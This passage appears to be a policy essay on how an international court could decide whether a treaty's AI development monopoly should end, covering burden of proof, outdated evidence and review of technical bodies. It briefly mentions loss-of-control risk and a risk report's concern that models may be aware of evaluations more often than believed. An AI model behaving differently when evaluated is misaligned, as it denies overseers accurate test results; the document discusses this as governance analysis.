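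States could also reject their findings more easily than the IPCC's. Governments do not approve the International AI Safety Report line by line, so a state could disown an inconvenient sentence. The United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members in 2026. If the host in this example had done the same, the judges could hardly treat the panel's view of a disputed point as common ground.

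They could still use it as evidence. Becker suggests that the ICJ examine the methods and underlying material of outside reports, and call the people who prepared them as witnesses for both parties to question. He also warns of "duelling inquiries", where separate bodies reach contradictory findings. That could easily happen here if the host and the challenger each relied on a different panel. Questioning both panels would at least show the judges whether the scientists disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

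### When the evidence is inconclusive

Suppose the testers have run only 1,500 clean trials when the case reaches the court. The 95 per cent upper bound is then about 0.2 per cent, so the true rate could be on either side of the limit. Even if the judges agree on every scientific point, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. The monopoly continues if the challenger must prove that condition (b) holds, and ends if the host must prove that it does not.

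The better rule depends partly on which mistake is worse. Ending the monopoly too early could allow more developers to build systems that nobody can control. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that losing control of AI more powerful than people would be irreversible, leaving no chance to learn from the mistake. Ending the monopoly too late would delay the benefits of competition and leave great power with the consortium for longer. A challenger who lost could normally try again with better evidence, unless the consortium had become so powerful that no court could restrain it.

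The standard of proof should depend on how much worse it is to end the monopoly too early than too late. If ending it too early is nine times as harmful, the court should end it only when it is at least 90 per cent sure that the conditions hold. If ending it too early is 99 times as harmful, the threshold rises to 99 per cent. Judges have no special ability to estimate how the two harms compare. That is a political choice about risk, and the states should make it when they write the treaty.

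They should also apply the standard to all three conditions together. Suppose the judges think each condition is 60 per cent likely to hold. The challenger then meets the balance of probabilities on each condition, but if the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only about 22 per cent.

Ending the monopoly too early could do irreversible harm, which is a good reason to make the challenger prove its case. However, the challenger cannot do so while the consortium holds the evidence, so the treaty should require the consortium to produce and explain its test results first. A court would have to be careful about how it punished a refusal. If it treated the disputed fact as proved against the consortium, it might declare an unsafe system safe because the consortium had withheld evidence. A better penalty would be to suspend the consortium's right to train new systems until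 it complied, which would put pressure on the consortium without releasing anyone else from the restrictions.

### A four-year case

Pulp Mills and Whaling in the Antarctic each took almost four years from application to judgment. A case of that length that began in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have ended in late 2026. By then, the system described in the judges' first evidence would have been several generations out of date.

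The gap between models was much shorter in 2026. Anthropic's risk report that February covered Claude Opus 4.6. By mid-November, cheema was comparing Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Anthropic had also built Mythos 5 since the winter, making at least five newer models in about nine months.

Even specialist reviewers fall behind the work they assess. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November but assessed the company's models as of 15 July, so its findings were about sixteen weeks behind the company's work, even though METR had extensive private data and faced no opposing lawyers.

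Delay would affect the conditions differently. A test result would go out of date with each new model, but a ruling on what "reliable" means would not, and the share of chips under monitoring might change slowly enough for a judgment to remain useful. Article 20 also has no way to restart the monopoly. If the court found that condition (b) held and the next system failed a month later, the consortium's exclusive right would have ended. Drafters could deal with this by having the court approve a testing method, which a technical body would apply to every new system, including those built by the consortium's new competitors.

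### Why involve judges at all?

The host and the challenger both have a lot to gain, and so do most of the scientists who might advise them. Judges have no careers in AI to protect, and they come from different countries. They hear both sides and publish their reasons, including dissents, so outsiders can see where an argument is weak. Their judgment is final, which gives the losing government a reason to stop arguing and a way to explain the result at home. These are substantial advantages if the alternative is to let the consortium certify whether its own monopoly should end.

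However, the judges might not obtain much of the evidence for conditions (b) and (c), and could not assess it themselves if they did. A slow judgment could be out of date when issued, and its finality would make things worse by fixing a mistaken answer in law. Public reasons would lose some of their value if the decisive evidence stayed secret. Even entirely independent judges could be wrong, and the consequences would be far worse than those of a bad ruling on a pulp mill.

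These objections are convincing against asking judges to certify that AI is safe, but less so against asking them whether someone else has certified it properly. Reviewers without a court's powers already do something similar. An earlier review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's argument from February 2026 that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, which is different from finding that the risk was high.

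Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows what a court might have to review. Its 186 pages cover three kinds of catastrophic risk, but *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, notes that only the argument about misalignment is set out formally. That argument has eight main claims, several of which call an outcome "unlikely" or "somewhat likely". A judge could ask how those words combine into an overall estimate. The report also lists its own limitations, including that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes, and includes Claude's review of the assessment. A court would give little weight to approval from a model that was part of what the company was assessing.

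The same report updated the company's threshold for automated AI research. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. So informed reviewers can agree about the danger and still disagree about whether a technical condition has been met. A consortium that could change such a threshold during a dispute would have a large advantage, so Article 20 should bar changes to the tests until the case is over.

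### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose a technical body separate from the consortium has certified, on the basis of 3,000 clean trials, that condition (b) holds. The host points out that the body used only 30 scenarios. The outcome would depend on what the treaty allowed the court to do.

| Design | What happens to the host's objection | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court decides afresh | Court-appointed experts examine the trials, and the judges make their own finding | The court can correct a wrong result | Judges may have to choose between scientific views they cannot assess |
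| A technical body decides and the court reviews | The judges ask whether the body answered the objection, and send the finding back if it did not | Specialists decide, but have to defend their reasoning | A mistaken finding may survive if the body argues it well |
| The court rules on procedure only | The finding stands if the body heard both sides and voted as the treaty requires | Speed, and little need for scientific knowledge | Nobody can correct a careless or biased body that follows the rules |

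The second design suits conditions (b) and (c) best. It would catch the error about the 30 scenarios without requiring the judges to design a better test. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with binding authority over a US government project. Such a board could stop the project from taking reckless steps, but it could not serve as the technical body here, because that body must be independent of the consortium.

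The court could reasonably decide condition (a) afresh, since auditors can explain their count and the parties can check the arithmetic. Whichever design the treaty adopts, the judges should define legal terms such as "reliable" before specialists apply them, as the Indus arbitrators did with "necessary".

Powerful states might accept only a court that is limited to reviewing procedure. Such a court would still guard against some abuses, such as a conflict of interest on the technical body or a refusal to hear the challenger. It would be adequate if the host and the challenger both trusted the technical body, but then they would be less likely to need a court.

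The technical body could also prolong the monopoly by never making a finding. If the treaty lets states challenge only a decision, the challenger would have nothing to challenge. The challenger should therefore be able to request a finding once a year, and the court should be able to order the body to produce one by a fixed date. Even a court that can rule only on procedure could issue that order.
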